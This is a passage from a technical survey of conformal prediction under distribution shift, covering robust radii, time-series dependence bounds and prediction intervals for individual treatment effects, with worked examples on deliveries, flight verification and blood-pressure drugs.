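Cauchois and colleagues estimate a suitable radius from the calibration data because the formula does not provide one. They assume that future data may differ from the present data as much as parts of the present data differ from each other.

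1. Choose the smallest share δ of the data that a region may contain, such as a third.
2. Draw many random directions in the space of inputs. For each one, consider all the slabs between two parallel planes at right angles to it that contain at least a share δ of the points.
3. Find the lowest threshold that covers 1 − α of the points even in the worst slab, for most of the directions (95%, for example).
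4. Convert this threshold into a radius, by finding the largest ρ for which the robust method would not need a higher one.

A faster version fits a linear regression that predicts the scores from the inputs, then searches for the worst slab only along the direction in which the predicted scores rise. A third version finds the direction with a classifier that separates the larger half of the scores from the smaller half. All three versions gave similar coverage on the new images.

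Suppose the delivery company uses δ = 0.1, and its worst region is long trips, which make up a tenth of all trips. The ordinary threshold covers 92% of short trips and 72% of long ones. Suppose also that raising the threshold to cover 90% of long trips raises coverage of short trips to 98%. The calibration level is then 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 90% = 97.2%, and the chi-squared radius for that level is (0.972 − 0.9)²/(0.972 × 0.028) = 0.19.

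The company now has 90% coverage for any mix of long and short trips. It also has this coverage for any other shift with a divergence of up to 0.19, including concept shifts, even though it only looked at differences between inputs.

In a simulation with ten inputs, Cauchois and colleagues moved the mean of one input by two standard deviations. When the regression was correct, the robust intervals were only slightly wider than the ordinary ones. As they made the regression worse, coverage of the ordinary intervals fell sharply, while coverage of the robust intervals stayed on target over a fairly wide range.

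### What happens when the radius is wrong

The guarantee applies only to shifts within the radius. The calibration data can show how much trips differ today, but not whether a bridge will close tomorrow. Cauchois and colleagues describe their method of estimating the radius as heuristic and call the right level of robustness the most glaring open question.

If the user underestimates the radius and the true divergence is ρ*, coverage is still at least the worst-case function for ρ*, evaluated at the level used for calibration. The table gives this guarantee for the chi-squared divergence.

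| True divergence | Calibrated at 90% | Calibrated at 95% | Calibrated at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 0.2 | 77% | 85% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 80% | 92% |
| 1 | 60% | 73% | 89% |

Suppose the company calibrates at 97.2%, its errors are normally distributed, and a bridge closure then adds one standard deviation to every trip. The divergence between the scores before and after the closure is 0.54, almost three times the radius of 0.19. The guarantee falls to 85%. Actual coverage is 88%, compared with 74% under the ordinary threshold.

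However, this partial protection comes entirely from using a higher threshold. Cauchois and colleagues show that when no scores tie, every radius corresponds to a threshold, and every threshold at or above the ordinary one corresponds to a radius. The robust method therefore gives exactly the same sets as ordinary conformal prediction with the target coverage raised from 90% to 97.2% as a safety margin. The method adds a way to calculate how large a shift a given margin protects against, which is useful only if the user has some idea of how large shifts usually are.

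Labels from the test distribution can be used to measure the fall in coverage at one threshold, but this gives only a lower limit on the divergence, as in the image table. Protecting coverage requires an upper limit, and anyone with enough labels to find one could recalibrate instead.

Where the user measures the shift also matters. Zhao and colleagues use robust conformal prediction for runtime verification (predicting during operation whether a machine will meet its specification). Their running example is a simulated F-16 that must stay above 60 feet at every step from 0 to 105, with an allowed failure rate of 20%. The noise in its height is independent from step to step, with a standard deviation of 3 feet in the calibration flights and 3.5 feet in the new ones.

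The total variation distance is 0.07 at any one step, but the differences accumulate over all 106 steps, and the distance between whole flights is about 0.74. An 80% target can tolerate a distance of 0.07 but not 0.74. As with the bounds in the previous section, it is better to work with the scores than with the raw data, although the user then has to justify the limit separately for each model.

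Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in a later paper on drone swarms, *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, that the size of the shift is often not known exactly, and they treat the radius as a setting for adding robustness. This is reasonable, but it gives a safety margin rather than a coverage guarantee.

### Treating covariate shift and concept shift separately

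A single radius has to allow for every kind of shift, even though unlabelled test inputs provide much information about covariate shift. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (Ai and Ren, 2024) corrects for covariate shift with likelihood-ratio weights and uses a radius only for concept shift. Its threshold is the weighted quantile from the airfoil section, taken at the higher level β instead of 1 − α.

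The proof combines the two earlier ones. The weights ensure coverage of at least β if only the inputs have shifted. Concept shift within the radius can then lower coverage at each input, but not below the value given by the worst-case function. Averaging over inputs preserves the guarantee because that function is convex.

The advantage is easiest to see with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, because the divergence of the whole shift is the divergence of the inputs plus the average divergence of the answers given the inputs. Ai and Ren simulated 50 inputs and shifted the means of two of them by a small, medium or large amount. The concept shift always had a divergence of 0.01. The last two columns give the calibration levels that the formula requires for a 90% target.

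| Covariate shift | Divergence of the inputs | Level with separate treatment | Level with one radius for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.01 | 93.7% | 94.9% |
| Medium | 0.25 | 93.7% | 99.7% |
| Large | 0.64 | 93.7% | 99.99% |

Ai and Ren had 1,000 calibration points, so any level above 99.9% gave infinite intervals. The single-radius method was much too conservative and often returned infinite intervals. Ordinary conformal prediction and weighting alone had coverage below the 90% target. The combined method's coverage was close to the target over a range of radii and almost exactly 90% at the true radius.

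This last result is less impressive than it sounds because the simulated concept shift was the worst one within the radius, for which the guarantee has almost no slack. The shift multiplied the frequency of errors above 1.86 standard deviations by 1.59 and made all smaller errors slightly rarer. For a perfect model, calibrating at 93.7% gives the same threshold of 1.86. Most real shifts of the same size would leave coverage above 90%.

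Ai and Ren also used census data from New York to predict whether people in South Dakota earn more than $50,000 a year, with a target coverage of 80%. Weighting improved on ordinary conformal prediction but did not reach the target, so the states differ in more than the mix of people. The combined method reached about 80% for a wide range of radii, and the single-radius method again covered more than the target. The pattern was the same when they predicted people's willingness to share COVID-19 news headlines in a replication of an earlier study.

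The radii in these tests, from 0.005 to 0.04, correspond to calibrating at between 84% and 90%. A user could probably have chosen a sensible margin in that range without the theory, but would not have known what the margin protected against.

The combined method has drawbacks. The radius limits the concept shift at almost every input, not just on average, so it must cover the full shift from a closure even if only one street is affected. Errors in the weights can also reduce coverage more. With a chi-squared radius of 0.05 and a 90% target, the possible loss is about one and a half times as large as in Lei and Candès's bound. Ai and Ren offer a doubly robust version, similar to Yang and colleagues', for when the weights are hard to estimate.

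Weighting the calibration data also limits how far the level can be raised. In the earlier example with nine delivery trips, the calibration points held 83.3% of the weight, which was enough for an 80% target. Allowing for a concept shift of 0.05 in total variation raises the level to 85%, which is more than the calibration points hold, so the threshold becomes infinite.

### Small changes everywhere and a few large ones

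An f-divergence depends on how common each score is, not on how far scores move. Suppose the delivery company's new app rounds arrival times so that every error is a whole number of minutes. No error changes by more than half a minute, but whole-number errors had zero probability before, so the total variation distance is 1 and the other two divergences are infinite.

The Lévy–Prokhorov distance handles this case. Aolaritei and colleagues brought it to conformal prediction in 2025, as described in *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026). Its two radii, ε and ρ, allow every score to move by up to ε and a share ρ of the scores to move by any amount.

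If a threshold q covers a share β of the calibration distribution, then q + ε covers at least β − ρ of the test distribution, because only covered scores that moved by more than ε can end up above the new threshold. The user therefore calibrates at 1 − α + ρ and adds ε to the threshold. In the rounding example, ρ is 0 and ε is half a minute, so the intervals grow by half a minute on each side. To also allow for one order in twenty going wrong in some new way, the company calibrates at 95% and then adds the half minute.

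With ε = 0 this is the total variation method, so ρ still has to be below 10% for a 90% target. The user has to guess two numbers instead of one, and ε depends on the scale of the score. An ε of half a minute is easy to interpret when scores are in minutes. But if a classifier's scores are one minus a probability, adding 0.05 to a threshold of 0.97 raises it above 1, the maximum score, so the prediction set includes every class.

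A limit on how far the inputs move doesn't automatically limit how far the scores move, as it would with an f-divergence. The user also needs to know how quickly the score can change when the input does. (If an adversary chooses the change to each input, the problem is different again and has its own robust methods.)

### A robot that plans around moving obstacles

Rahaman and colleagues used this kind of correction to plan a simulated vehicle's path along a two-lane corridor with two moving obstacles. The vehicle predicts where the obstacles will be and keeps away from a region around each predicted position. They scale each prediction error by its typical size. The score is the largest scaled error over all times, look-ahead distances and obstacles, so one threshold covers the whole run, with a target coverage of 90%.

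In ten test environments, the obstacles moved progressively further from their usual paths. With one fixed set of calibration data, a robust correction covering all ten would need a large radius and produce very wide prediction regions. Instead, a diffusion model, a type of generative model, was trained to produce artificial calibration scores that match current conditions. The vehicle observes how fast the obstacles are moving sideways, and the diffusion model generates scores for that speed. The robust correction then only has to cover the difference between the artificial scores and the real ones.

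The diffusion model learned from five of the ten environments, and the other five were new to it. Rahaman and colleagues compared four ways of setting the threshold:

- With fixed calibration data, the vehicle often violated the safety margin if it planned its whole path at the start.
- With artificial scores and no robust correction, it still had violations.
- With a radius estimated from test data, it kept 90% coverage and was almost perfectly safe in all ten environments.
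- With a radius from a theoretical bound on the diffusion model's error, the results were equally good.

Replanning at every step prevented many collisions even when coverage was poor, so safety alone would have been a weak test of the prediction regions.

Planning took about 42 milliseconds per step, and the total, including the time to generate 500 to 1,000 artificial scores, was under half a second. Rahaman and colleagues consider this fast enough for real-time use, for which they set a limit of one second. But the simulation advances in steps of an eighth of a second, so a vehicle that needed the full half second would be four steps behind.

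The radius is still an estimate here, and both ways of setting it use some data from the conditions in question or the most similar conditions available. The approach keeps the remaining shift small, which makes the estimate less important. But if the obstacles' behavior changed in ways their sideways speed did not reflect, the radius could be too small and the guarantee would no longer hold.

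## Time series: calibrating on data that depend on their own past

Time series often combine two problems from the first section, a changing distribution and serial dependence. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two. Weights that fade with age can help with a changing distribution, as they did for the electricity data. But July temperatures can follow the same distribution every year and still depend on each other, because hot days tend to follow hot days. In that case, old data stay as relevant as new data, and average coverage often falls surprisingly little.

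### Stationarity and mixing

A series is stationary if a stretch of any length has the same joint distribution wherever it starts. In symbols, (Zₜ, …, Zₜ₊ₘ) and (Zₜ₊ₖ, …, Zₜ₊ₘ₊ₖ) have the same distribution for all t, m and k.

The beta-mixing coefficient β(a) measures how strongly the future depends on the past across a gap of a steps. It is the total variation distance between

- the joint distribution of everything up to time 0 and everything from time a onwards, and
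- the distribution these two parts would have if they were independent.

The series is beta-mixing if β(a) shrinks to zero as a grows.

Suppose the delivery company's errors, measured in units of their standard deviation, follow a first-order autoregressive series in which each error is 0.9 times the previous one plus fresh normal noise. Errors a steps apart have a correlation of 0.9ᵃ, and β(a) is 12% for a gap of 10 steps, 1.3% for 30 and 0.2% for 50.

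### One stretch of calibration data

With this much dependence, 100 errors estimate the mean error only about as well as 100 × (1 − 0.9)/(1 + 0.9) ≈ 5 independent ones. The conformal threshold is less affected because it depends on the absolute errors, whose correlations fade about twice as fast. For estimating coverage at a 90% target, 100 errors are equivalent to about 15 independent ones. By the Beta formula, coverage from a single calibration stretch then has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, compared with 3 if the errors were independent. With 1,000 errors, it is 2.4 points instead of 0.9.

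In any list of n + 1 scores, at least 90% are no higher than the list's 90% quantile. A score picked from a random position in the list would therefore have average coverage of at least 90%, however strongly the scores depend on each other. The new score can have lower average coverage only because it always comes last instead of at a random position.

Misses cluster even when average coverage is on target. If the last error was 2, the next one has mean 1.8 and standard deviation 0.44, so the threshold of 1.645 covers it only 36% of the time. If the last error was 0, coverage is above 99.9%.

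A model that added 0.9 times the last error to its prediction would have independent errors and intervals 56% narrower. Dependence between scores is often a sign that the model leaves out useful information.

### Moving whole blocks

Chernozhukov, Wüthrich and Zhu (2018), in *Exact and Robust Conformal Inference Methods for Predictive Machine Learning*, changed conformal prediction to respect the order of the data. Full conformal prediction in effect compares the data with every possible reordering. Their method uses only reorderings that keep neighbours together:

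1. Add candidate values for the period to be forecast to the end of the series, and fit the model to all of it.
2. Cut the series into blocks at least as long as that period. Rotate the series by one block, two blocks and so on, moving whatever falls off one end to the other.
3. After each rotation, compute a score from the errors at the end of the series.
4. Keep the candidate if more than a share α of the rotations, counting the original order as one, score at least as high as the original order.

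Suppose the company has 18 past trips and wants a joint prediction set for the next two. Shifting all 20 trips in blocks of two gives ten rotations. The 90% set contains every pair of arrival times whose total absolute error is not the largest of the ten.

Blocks matter mainly for such joint forecasts. When the company predicts a single trip with a model whose fit does not depend on the order of the data, the method just ranks the last error among all the errors, as full conformal prediction does.

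Coverage is exact if the data are exchangeable. For dependent data, Chernozhukov and colleagues compare the score with an ideal score, computed from the true errors instead of the fitted ones. They need two conditions:

- With probability 1 − γ₁, the distribution of the ideal score over the rotations is within δ₁ of its true distribution at every value.
- With probability 1 − γ₂, the actual score is within δ₂ of the ideal one, both in the original order and in root mean square over the rotations. The ideal score's density never exceeds D.

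Coverage then differs from the target by at most

6δ₁ + 4δ₂ + 2D(δ₂ + 2√δ₂) + γ₁ + γ₂.

The first condition holds for strongly mixing series, a weaker requirement than beta-mixing. The second requires an accurate model, and the square root of δ₂ in the formula makes even small errors matter. For normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, D is 0.8, so a δ₂ of just 0.01 allows coverage to fall by 38 percentage points. The formula is therefore mainly useful for describing what happens as the model converges to the truth.

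### A penalty that does not depend on the model

Oliveira, Orenstein and colleagues (2022), in *Split Conformal Prediction for Dependent Data*, showed that ordinary split conformal prediction needs neither blocks nor an accurate model. If the series is stationary and beta-mixing, coverage is at least

1 − α − ε − δ − β(d),

where d is the number of steps from the end of the training data to the new point. With n calibration points,

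ε = σ√(4ℓ/(n − r + 1)) + ℓ/(3m) + (r − 1)/n,

where

- ℓ = ln(4/(δ − 4(m − 1)β(a) − β(r))),
- σ² = 1/4 + (2/a) × the sum of (a − j)β(j) over j from 1 to a − 1.

The proof cuts the calibration data into 2m blocks of length a and treats alternate blocks as independent of one another. The bound holds for every a, m and r with 2ma = n − r + 1 and every δ large enough for the logarithm to exist, so one can use whichever values make the penalty smallest. These values appear only in the proof, so the user does not have to choose them.

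The number r is a gap after the training data. The first calibration points come straight after the points that trained the model, so their errors may not be typical. The proof leaves out the first r − 1 of them, which reduces the dependence but also the sample. Since δ must exceed β(r), the gap adds at least β(r) + (r − 1)/n to the penalty. For the delivery errors and 1,000 calibration points, a gap of around 30 is about right:

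| r | Remaining dependence, β(r) | Cost of the points left out | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.0 points | 0.9 points | 12.9 points |
| 30 | 1.3 points | 2.9 points | 4.2 points |
| 50 | 0.2 points | 4.9 points | 5.1 points |

The other terms are much larger. For this series, the total penalty is over 50 percentage points with 1,000 calibration points and about 18 with 10,000. Oliveira and colleagues prove that when dependence fades fast enough, the penalty shrinks at the same rate as the corresponding bound for independent data. They also report that the actual effect was relatively small in their experiments.

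### Keeping one point in K

*Conformal Predictions under Markovian Data* (Zheng and Proutiere, 2024) studies Markov chains, in which the next point depends on the past only through the present one. The chain doesn't have to start in its stationary distribution, but it must approach that distribution at a geometric rate, meaning that the distance between the two after t steps shrinks like ρᵗ for some ρ < 1.

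For ordinary split conformal prediction, their penalty is of order √(t_mix × ln n / n). The mixing time t_mix is the number of steps after which the chain is within a total variation distance of 1/4 of its stationary distribution, even from the worst starting point. If the chain is already stationary and the training data are independent of the calibration data, the exact bound is

u + exp(−2nu²/(9t_mix)),

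for whichever u > 0 makes it smallest. One of their test cases is a random walk around a ring of 20 positions, which stays put half the time. Its mixing time is 38 steps, so with 10,000 calibration points the bound allows a gap of 27 points. For the delivery errors the bound is useless, because a sufficiently extreme starting error takes arbitrarily long to fade and the mixing time is infinite.

Their alternative is to keep only every K-th calibration point. Under the same two conditions, coverage is at least 1 − α minus

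2(n/K)β(K),

and at most the target plus this penalty plus K/n. A larger K makes the remaining points nearly independent but leaves fewer of them. The best K grows in proportion to the logarithm of n. For the delivery errors and 1,000 calibration points, Zheng and Proutiere's formula gives a K of about 70, and the penalty is only 0.6 points.

But thinning leaves only 14 scores, so the threshold is the highest of them. Average coverage is then about 14/15 = 93%, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points between calibration stretches, compared with 2.4 when the company uses all 1,000 errors. Thinning therefore strengthens the guarantee about average coverage but makes the threshold less reliable in any one case. Zheng and Proutiere adjust the quantile level to remove the excess coverage.

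In the simulations, thinned calibration gave higher coverage than ordinary calibration, and both came close to the target as n grew. These tests were easy because a model that has learned the pattern leaves almost independent errors, however dependent the data are. In one simulation, the value to be predicted was a function of the position on the ring plus independent noise. In the other, the model predicted the next value of an autoregressive series with coefficient 0.9 from the current one.

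They also tried two real series. For the exchange rate between the euro and the Swedish krona, recorded every minute, they predicted the next relative change during 2022, using a rolling month of 43,200 points for training and another for calibration. For the hourly price of electricity in France, they used rolling windows of 18 months and made predictions for 2019.

Ordinary, thinned and corrected calibration all had coverage close to the target on both series. For the exchange rate, thinning by Zheng and Proutiere's formula would keep only about one minute in 31, so the company that needs such intervals would discard 97% of its calibration data for no visible gain. On the simulated ring, where the ideal interval width is known, all the methods' widths approached it as n grew.

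### Why ordinary calibration often survives

The penalties for ordinary split conformal prediction were still far larger than the losses people saw in practice. Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, closed much of the gap. For a stationary series and a model fixed in advance, they prove that coverage falls short of the target by at most

τ/(n + 1) + 2β(τ + 1),

for whichever whole number τ from 0 to n makes this smallest.

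The swap argument behind the age-based weights does not work well here, because a swap of two distant points can stay noticeable however long the series is. Barber and Pananjady move whole blocks instead. Take ten scores, the last of which is the new one, and compare it with the third:

1. Delete scores 3 to 7, which leaves 1, 2, 8, 9, 10. Separately, delete scores 4 to 8 and put the later block first, which gives 9, 10, 1, 2, 3.
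2. Both lists consist of a run of two scores and a run of three. In the original series, five deleted scores separated the two runs. If dependence across that gap is weak, both lists have nearly the same distribution, with a total variation distance of at most 2β(6).
3. The new score ends one list and score 3 ends the other. So they are about equally likely to be at or below the 90% quantile of their lists.
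4. Deleting τ of the n + 1 scores can move a quantile by only a few ranks, which costs at most τ/(n + 1) in coverage.
5. Repeat this for every position in place of the third, and average. **Since at least 90% of any list is at or below its own 90% quantile, the new score has nearly 90% coverage.**

The table gives the guaranteed limits on the loss for the delivery errors, with a model fixed in advance.

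| Result | Calibration data used | 1,000 points | 10,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oliveira and colleagues | All | over 50 points | 18 points |
| Barber and Pananjady | All | 4.8 points | 0.7 points |
| Zheng and Proutiere | One in 70, or one in 109 | 0.6 points | under 0.1 points |

Coverage depends only on the absolute errors, and Barber and Pananjady's bound is even lower when applied to them. With 1,000 data points, it is 2.6 percentage points.

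Their simulation shows that the bound has the right form. The errors were moving sums of t + 1 independent normal variables, so errors more than t steps apart were independent. The bound on the coverage loss is then t/(n + 1), or about 1 percentage point for t = 10 and n = 1,000 calibration points. Across a million repetitions per setting, the measured loss also appeared to be proportional to t/n.

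Many forecasts use the last L observations, so neighbouring scores share data and are dependent even if the observations are independent. The coverage penalty then becomes (τ + L)/(n − L + 1) + 2β(τ + 1), with τ at most n − 2L. An hourly model with a memory of 24 hours and 1,000 calibration points could lose up to 2.5 percentage points of coverage on independent data.

If the model was trained on the stretch just before the calibration data, the proof also drops the first τ* calibration scores. For L = 0, the penalty is

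(τ + ατ*)/(n − τ* + 1) + 2β(τ + 1) + 2β(τ* + 1).

At a 90% target, dropping a score in this gap raises the limit only a tenth as much as dropping one in the other gap. For the delivery errors with 1,000 data points, the limit rises from 4.8 to 5.8 percentage points.

Barber and Pananjady also show that nobody can improve the bound by more than a constant factor, about 4.4 at a 90% target. Their example is a series that usually consists of independent draws but, with a small probability, counts steadily upwards from start to finish. When it counts upwards, the new score almost always exceeds every calibration score, so if this happens with 5% probability, coverage is about 0.95 × 90% = 85.5%. Dependence in this series never fades with distance, so the example shows that the mixing term is necessary. The moving sums are better evidence for the τ/(n + 1) term.

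### Intervals that follow the recent errors

EnbPI (ensemble batch prediction intervals), which Xu and Xie introduced in 2021, uses all the data for both training and calibration and keeps its set of errors up to date. Stocker and colleagues describe how it works:

1. Draw about 25 random samples of the training points with replacement, and fit a model to each.
2. For every training point, average the predictions of the models that did not see it, and record the absolute error. Each sample misses a given point with a probability of about 37%, so roughly nine of the 25 models are available.
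3. Predict a new point with the average of all the models. The interval extends on each side by the 90% quantile of the recorded errors.
4. When a batch of true values arrives, add their errors to the set and discard the oldest ones.

EnbPI does not refit the models. Its intervals all have the same width until the next update, so it can't widen the interval for a trip that is harder to predict than usual.

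Xu and Xie's successor method, SPCI (sequential predictive conformal inference, 2023), predicts an error quantile for each new point instead of taking the quantile of all recorded errors. It uses a quantile random forest, which predicts percentiles instead of averages, to learn how error size depends on the new point's features. If these features include recent errors, the intervals can widen during a run of large errors, when intervals based on a fixed threshold would repeatedly miss the true value.

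EnbPI's guarantee is approximate and, as Barber and Pananjady point out, assumes both that the model converges to the true relationship and that the errors mix. *Leave a Window Out* (2026) also avoids splitting the data, by changing the jackknife to omit a window of neighbouring time points instead of just one.

Stocker and colleagues compared EnbPI with simpler methods on simulated series of 900 points, divided equally between training, calibration and testing. On three stationary series, ordinary split conformal prediction and EnbPI both had coverage close to 90%, but EnbPI's intervals were the widest. A split version of the block method, with blocks of two or three points, had coverage visibly below 90%. They recommend ordinary split conformal prediction for stationary series with weak dependence.

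EnbPI was more useful when the mean jumped at the start of the test period, keeping coverage near 90% while ordinary calibration fell to about 84%. Stocker and colleagues report that exponentially decaying weights also restored coverage, which is puzzling because every weighted point came from before the jump. Online methods that adjust the target level after each outcome guarantee the long-run share of misses instead of coverage for the next prediction.

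### Can one series show that it mixes?

All these penalties depend on β, which describes the distribution of whole series, and the user usually has only one series. Zheng and Proutiere assumed that their two real series were mixing at a geometric rate and estimated that rate from how quickly the autocorrelations decayed, which gave ρ = 0.57 for the exchange rate and 0.78 for electricity.

The autocorrelations of the data can miss dependence that affects coverage. Calm and volatile days cluster in financial markets, so the sizes of price changes can depend on each other even when the changes themselves are uncorrelated. When the scores are absolute errors, coverage depends on the sizes. A user should therefore at least check the autocorrelations of the scores, not just those of the data.

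If the series is stationary, data can show that β is large but not that it is small. For any event before a gap and any event after it, the probability of both differs from the product of their probabilities by at most β. With the delivery errors, two trips in a row both miss about 6% of the time, compared with 1% if they were independent, so β(1) is at least about 5%. Its true value is about 50%, but finding that value from data would mean checking every pair of events, including rare ones and those involving long stretches of the series.

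A single sample from the series that sometimes counts upwards can mislead the user completely. In 95% of cases the user sees independent draws and no sign that the series could have counted upwards instead. A company that calibrates on a snowless year has a similar problem if snow tends to last for weeks.

An existing estimator can recover ρ from one long series if the data come from a Markov chain that has finitely many states and behaves the same forwards and backwards in time. Zheng and Proutiere use this estimator to choose K. But its error grows as the rarest state becomes rarer and as the chain mixes more slowly, and slowly mixing chains are where an accurate estimate matters most.

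Mixing is also not necessary for coverage. Suppose each city has its own constant level of traffic, and the company has data from only one city. If trips within a city are otherwise independent, their errors are exchangeable, so ordinary conformal prediction keeps its full guarantee. But β never falls to zero, because the first trips reveal the traffic level for all later ones. The general form of Barber and Pananjady's bound uses the distance between the two rearranged lists instead of β, and that distance is zero here.

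## Treatment effects and untried policies: intervals for outcomes nobody observed

When a doctor prescribes a drug, nobody can observe how the same patient would have done without it. Weighted conformal prediction can still give an interval for the missing outcome, because weights can correct for the differences between the people who provide the data and the people of interest. Lei and Candès developed this idea for medical and social studies. Later work extends it to hidden differences between patients and to untried decision rules.

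### A missing outcome is a covariate shift

Each person has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the treatment and Y(0) without it, and the data contain only one of them. Suppose a hospital has records of 100 patients with severe high blood pressure and 100 with mild. Doctors gave a new drug to 50 of the patients with severe cases and 10 of those with mild ones. The hospital wants an interval for what any patient's blood pressure would be with the drug, but it can calibrate only on the 60 treated patients. Of these, 83% are severe cases, compared with half of all patients.

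If the doctors' choices depended only on severity and chance, treated and untreated patients of the same severity have the same distribution of Y(1). Only the mix of severities differs between the two groups, so this is a covariate shift. The general assumption, called strong ignorability or the absence of hidden confounding, is that treatment is independent of both potential outcomes among people with the same recorded inputs.

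The propensity score e(x) is the probability that a person with inputs x receives the treatment. It is 0.5 for severe patients and 0.1 for mild ones. By Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio between all patients and the treated ones is

P(x) / P(x | treated) = P(treated) / e(x).

The factor P(treated) is the same for everyone and cancels, so the weight is 1/e(x). If the hospital only wants to know how its untreated patients would have done with the drug, the ratio is

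P(x | untreated) / P(x | treated) = [P(treated) / P(untreated)] × (1 − e(x)) / e(x),

and the weight is (1 − e(x))/e(x).

| Patients | Number treated | e(x) | Weight for everyone | Weight for the untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 50 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Mild | 10 | 0.1 | 10 | 9 |

Each weight is the number of patients that one treated patient represents. The ten treated mild patients represent all 100 mild patients in the fourth column and the 90 untreated mild patients in the last. Relying heavily on these ten patients lowers the effective sample size from 60 to 33 for the whole population and to 23 for the untreated.

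For the outcome without the drug, the hospital calibrates on untreated patients and swaps e(x) and 1 − e(x), so the weights are 1/(1 − e(x)) when the target population is everyone and e(x)/(1 − e(x)) when it is the treated. If the study population differs from the population of interest, the hospital also multiplies the weights for everyone by the likelihood ratio between the two populations.

### Randomised trials and observational data

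In a randomised trial, the researchers choose the propensity score, so they know the weights exactly. If everyone has the same chance of treatment, the weights are equal and ordinary conformal prediction is enough. If older patients have a higher chance than younger ones, the weights differ between the groups. Either way, if everyone follows their assigned treatment, coverage is at least 1 − α at any sample size, however bad the outcome model is. People who could never have received the treatment get infinite intervals.

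In an observational study, or a trial in which some people ignore their assignment, the analyst must estimate the propensity score. With the percentile-based score described earlier, coverage is still close to the target if either the propensity score or the percentiles are accurate. Lei and Candès also prove that, with accurate percentiles and enough data, coverage is close to or above the target at almost every input, not just on average.

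### From one outcome to an individual effect

The individual treatment effect is Y(1) − Y(0). Researchers more often estimate its average, either for everyone or for people with given inputs, but an average can hide large differences between people. Lei and Candès give the example of a drug that cures 70% of patients and makes the other 30% much worse.

For someone in the study, the analyst knows one of the two outcomes and needs an interval only for the other. If a treated patient's blood pressure is 130 and the interval for what it would have been without the drug is 135 to 155, the effect is between −25 and −5. This interval for the effect has the same coverage as the interval for the missing outcome.

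For a new patient, the outcomes with and without treatment are both unknown. The simplest way to get an interval for the effect is to compute a 95% interval for each outcome and subtract. If blood pressure is between 120 and 140 with the drug and between 135 and 160 without it, the effect is between 120 − 160 = −40 and 140 − 135 = +5. Each outcome's interval misses at most 5% of the time, so the interval for the effect has at least 90% coverage.

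The combined interval is usually wider than necessary. If the two outcomes are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, it extends 3.92 on each side, while 2.33 would be enough. No method can learn the ideal width from data without further assumptions, because that width depends on how the two outcomes vary together, and nobody observes both.

Lei and Candès propose a nested method that usually gives shorter intervals:

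1. Split the study data into two parts, and use the first to build intervals for missing outcomes.
2. For each person in the second part, subtract as above to get an interval for that person's effect.
3. Fit a model that predicts the two ends of these intervals from the inputs, and apply it to new people.

The intervals in step 2 have the usual coverage, but the model in step 3 may predict intervals that are too short. An exact version therefore adds a second conformal step, which widens the predicted intervals until they contain a new person's step 2 interval with probability 1 − γ. This guarantees total coverage of 1 − α − γ. The inexact version skips this step and has no guarantee. It might, for example, use the 40th percentile of the lower ends and the 60th percentile of the upper ends.

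### Comparison with Bayesian trees and causal forests

Lei and Candès compared their method with three popular alternatives. Causal forests are a variant of random forests, and the X-learner combines several regression models. Both give intervals for the average effect among people with the same inputs. Bayesian additive regression trees (BART) add up many small decision trees and can also give intervals for individual effects.

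The first simulations were the ones described in the section on estimated weights, with 1,000 people and mild weights. The outcome without treatment was always zero, so the individual effect was Y(1). The target coverage was 95%. The eight settings had 10 or 100 inputs, which were independent or correlated, and noise that was constant or varied between people.

- The conformal intervals had almost exactly 95% coverage of individual effects in all eight settings.
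- BART also reached the target when the noise was constant but fell short when it varied, especially with correlated inputs.
- Causal forests and the X-learner had low coverage throughout.

Lei and Candès say that the last result is not a fair criticism, because neither causal forests nor the X-learner is meant to cover individual effects. If effects vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1, and a method estimates that average to within 0.2, its interval contains only about 16% of individual effects. But both methods also covered the average effect poorly in every setting, even though that effect depended smoothly on just two inputs. Their guarantees hold only in large samples, and 1,000 people were evidently too few.

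With constant noise, BART already worked, and conformal intervals built on it were only slightly wider than BART's own and close to the ideal width of 3.92. With varying noise, BART's coverage fell for the people whose outcomes were hardest to predict, while conformal intervals based on random forests or gradient boosting kept roughly the same coverage for everyone.

A second simulation imitated the National Study of Learning Mindsets, a large randomised trial of a programme meant to change how students think about learning. Both potential outcomes now varied, and each method used data on 1,000 students. Subtracting two intervals and the exact nested method both gave more coverage than necessary, while BART again fell short of 95%. The inexact nested method, built on BART, reached the target with intervals only slightly longer than BART's and much shorter than those of the other two conformal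 versions. It looks like the best choice for users who can accept having no guarantee.

Lei and Candès then applied the inexact method to a public synthetic data set of 10,391 students, which the organisers of a 2018 workshop had generated from the trial to resemble an observational study. Some intervals lay entirely above zero, but only when the target coverage was below about 75%. None lay entirely below zero, even at 50%. The analysis therefore gives weak evidence that the programme helped some students and no evidence that it harmed anyone.

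### When doctors know something the data don't

All these weights fail if treatment depends on something nobody recorded. In *Sensitivity Analysis of Individual Treatment Effects*, Jin, Ren and Candès (2021) describe a drug given only to patients who arrive in critical condition, when the data don't record that condition. The treated patients then die sooner than other patients would have with the drug, so intervals calibrated on them are too pessimistic.

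A few hundred new labels would have exposed the hidden shifts in the earlier examples. Here the labels don't exist, because nobody can observe what the drug would have done for an untreated patient. Without an experiment, the analyst can only ask how strong the hidden influence would have to be to change the conclusion. This kind of sensitivity analysis goes back to 1959, when Cornfield and colleagues considered whether a hormone could explain the link between smoking and lung cancer. They concluded that the hormone would need an implausibly strong association with smoking.

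Jin and colleagues measure the strength of hidden confounding by a number Γ of at least 1. For a hidden variable u, they assume that

1/Γ ≤ (odds of treatment given x and u) / (odds of treatment given x) ≤ Γ.

Γ = 1 means there is no hidden confounding, and Γ = 2 means the hidden variable u can at most double or halve the odds of treatment. With Γ = 2, a severe patient's chance of treatment, which is 50% on average, could be from 33% to 67% depending on u. A mild patient's chance, which is 10% on average, could be from 5% to 18%.

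The limits on the odds become limits on the weights. If the hospital knew the chance s of treatment given both the inputs and the outcome Y(1), the correct weight for the whole population would be 1/s, which equals 1 + (1 − s)/s. The second term is one over the odds, so

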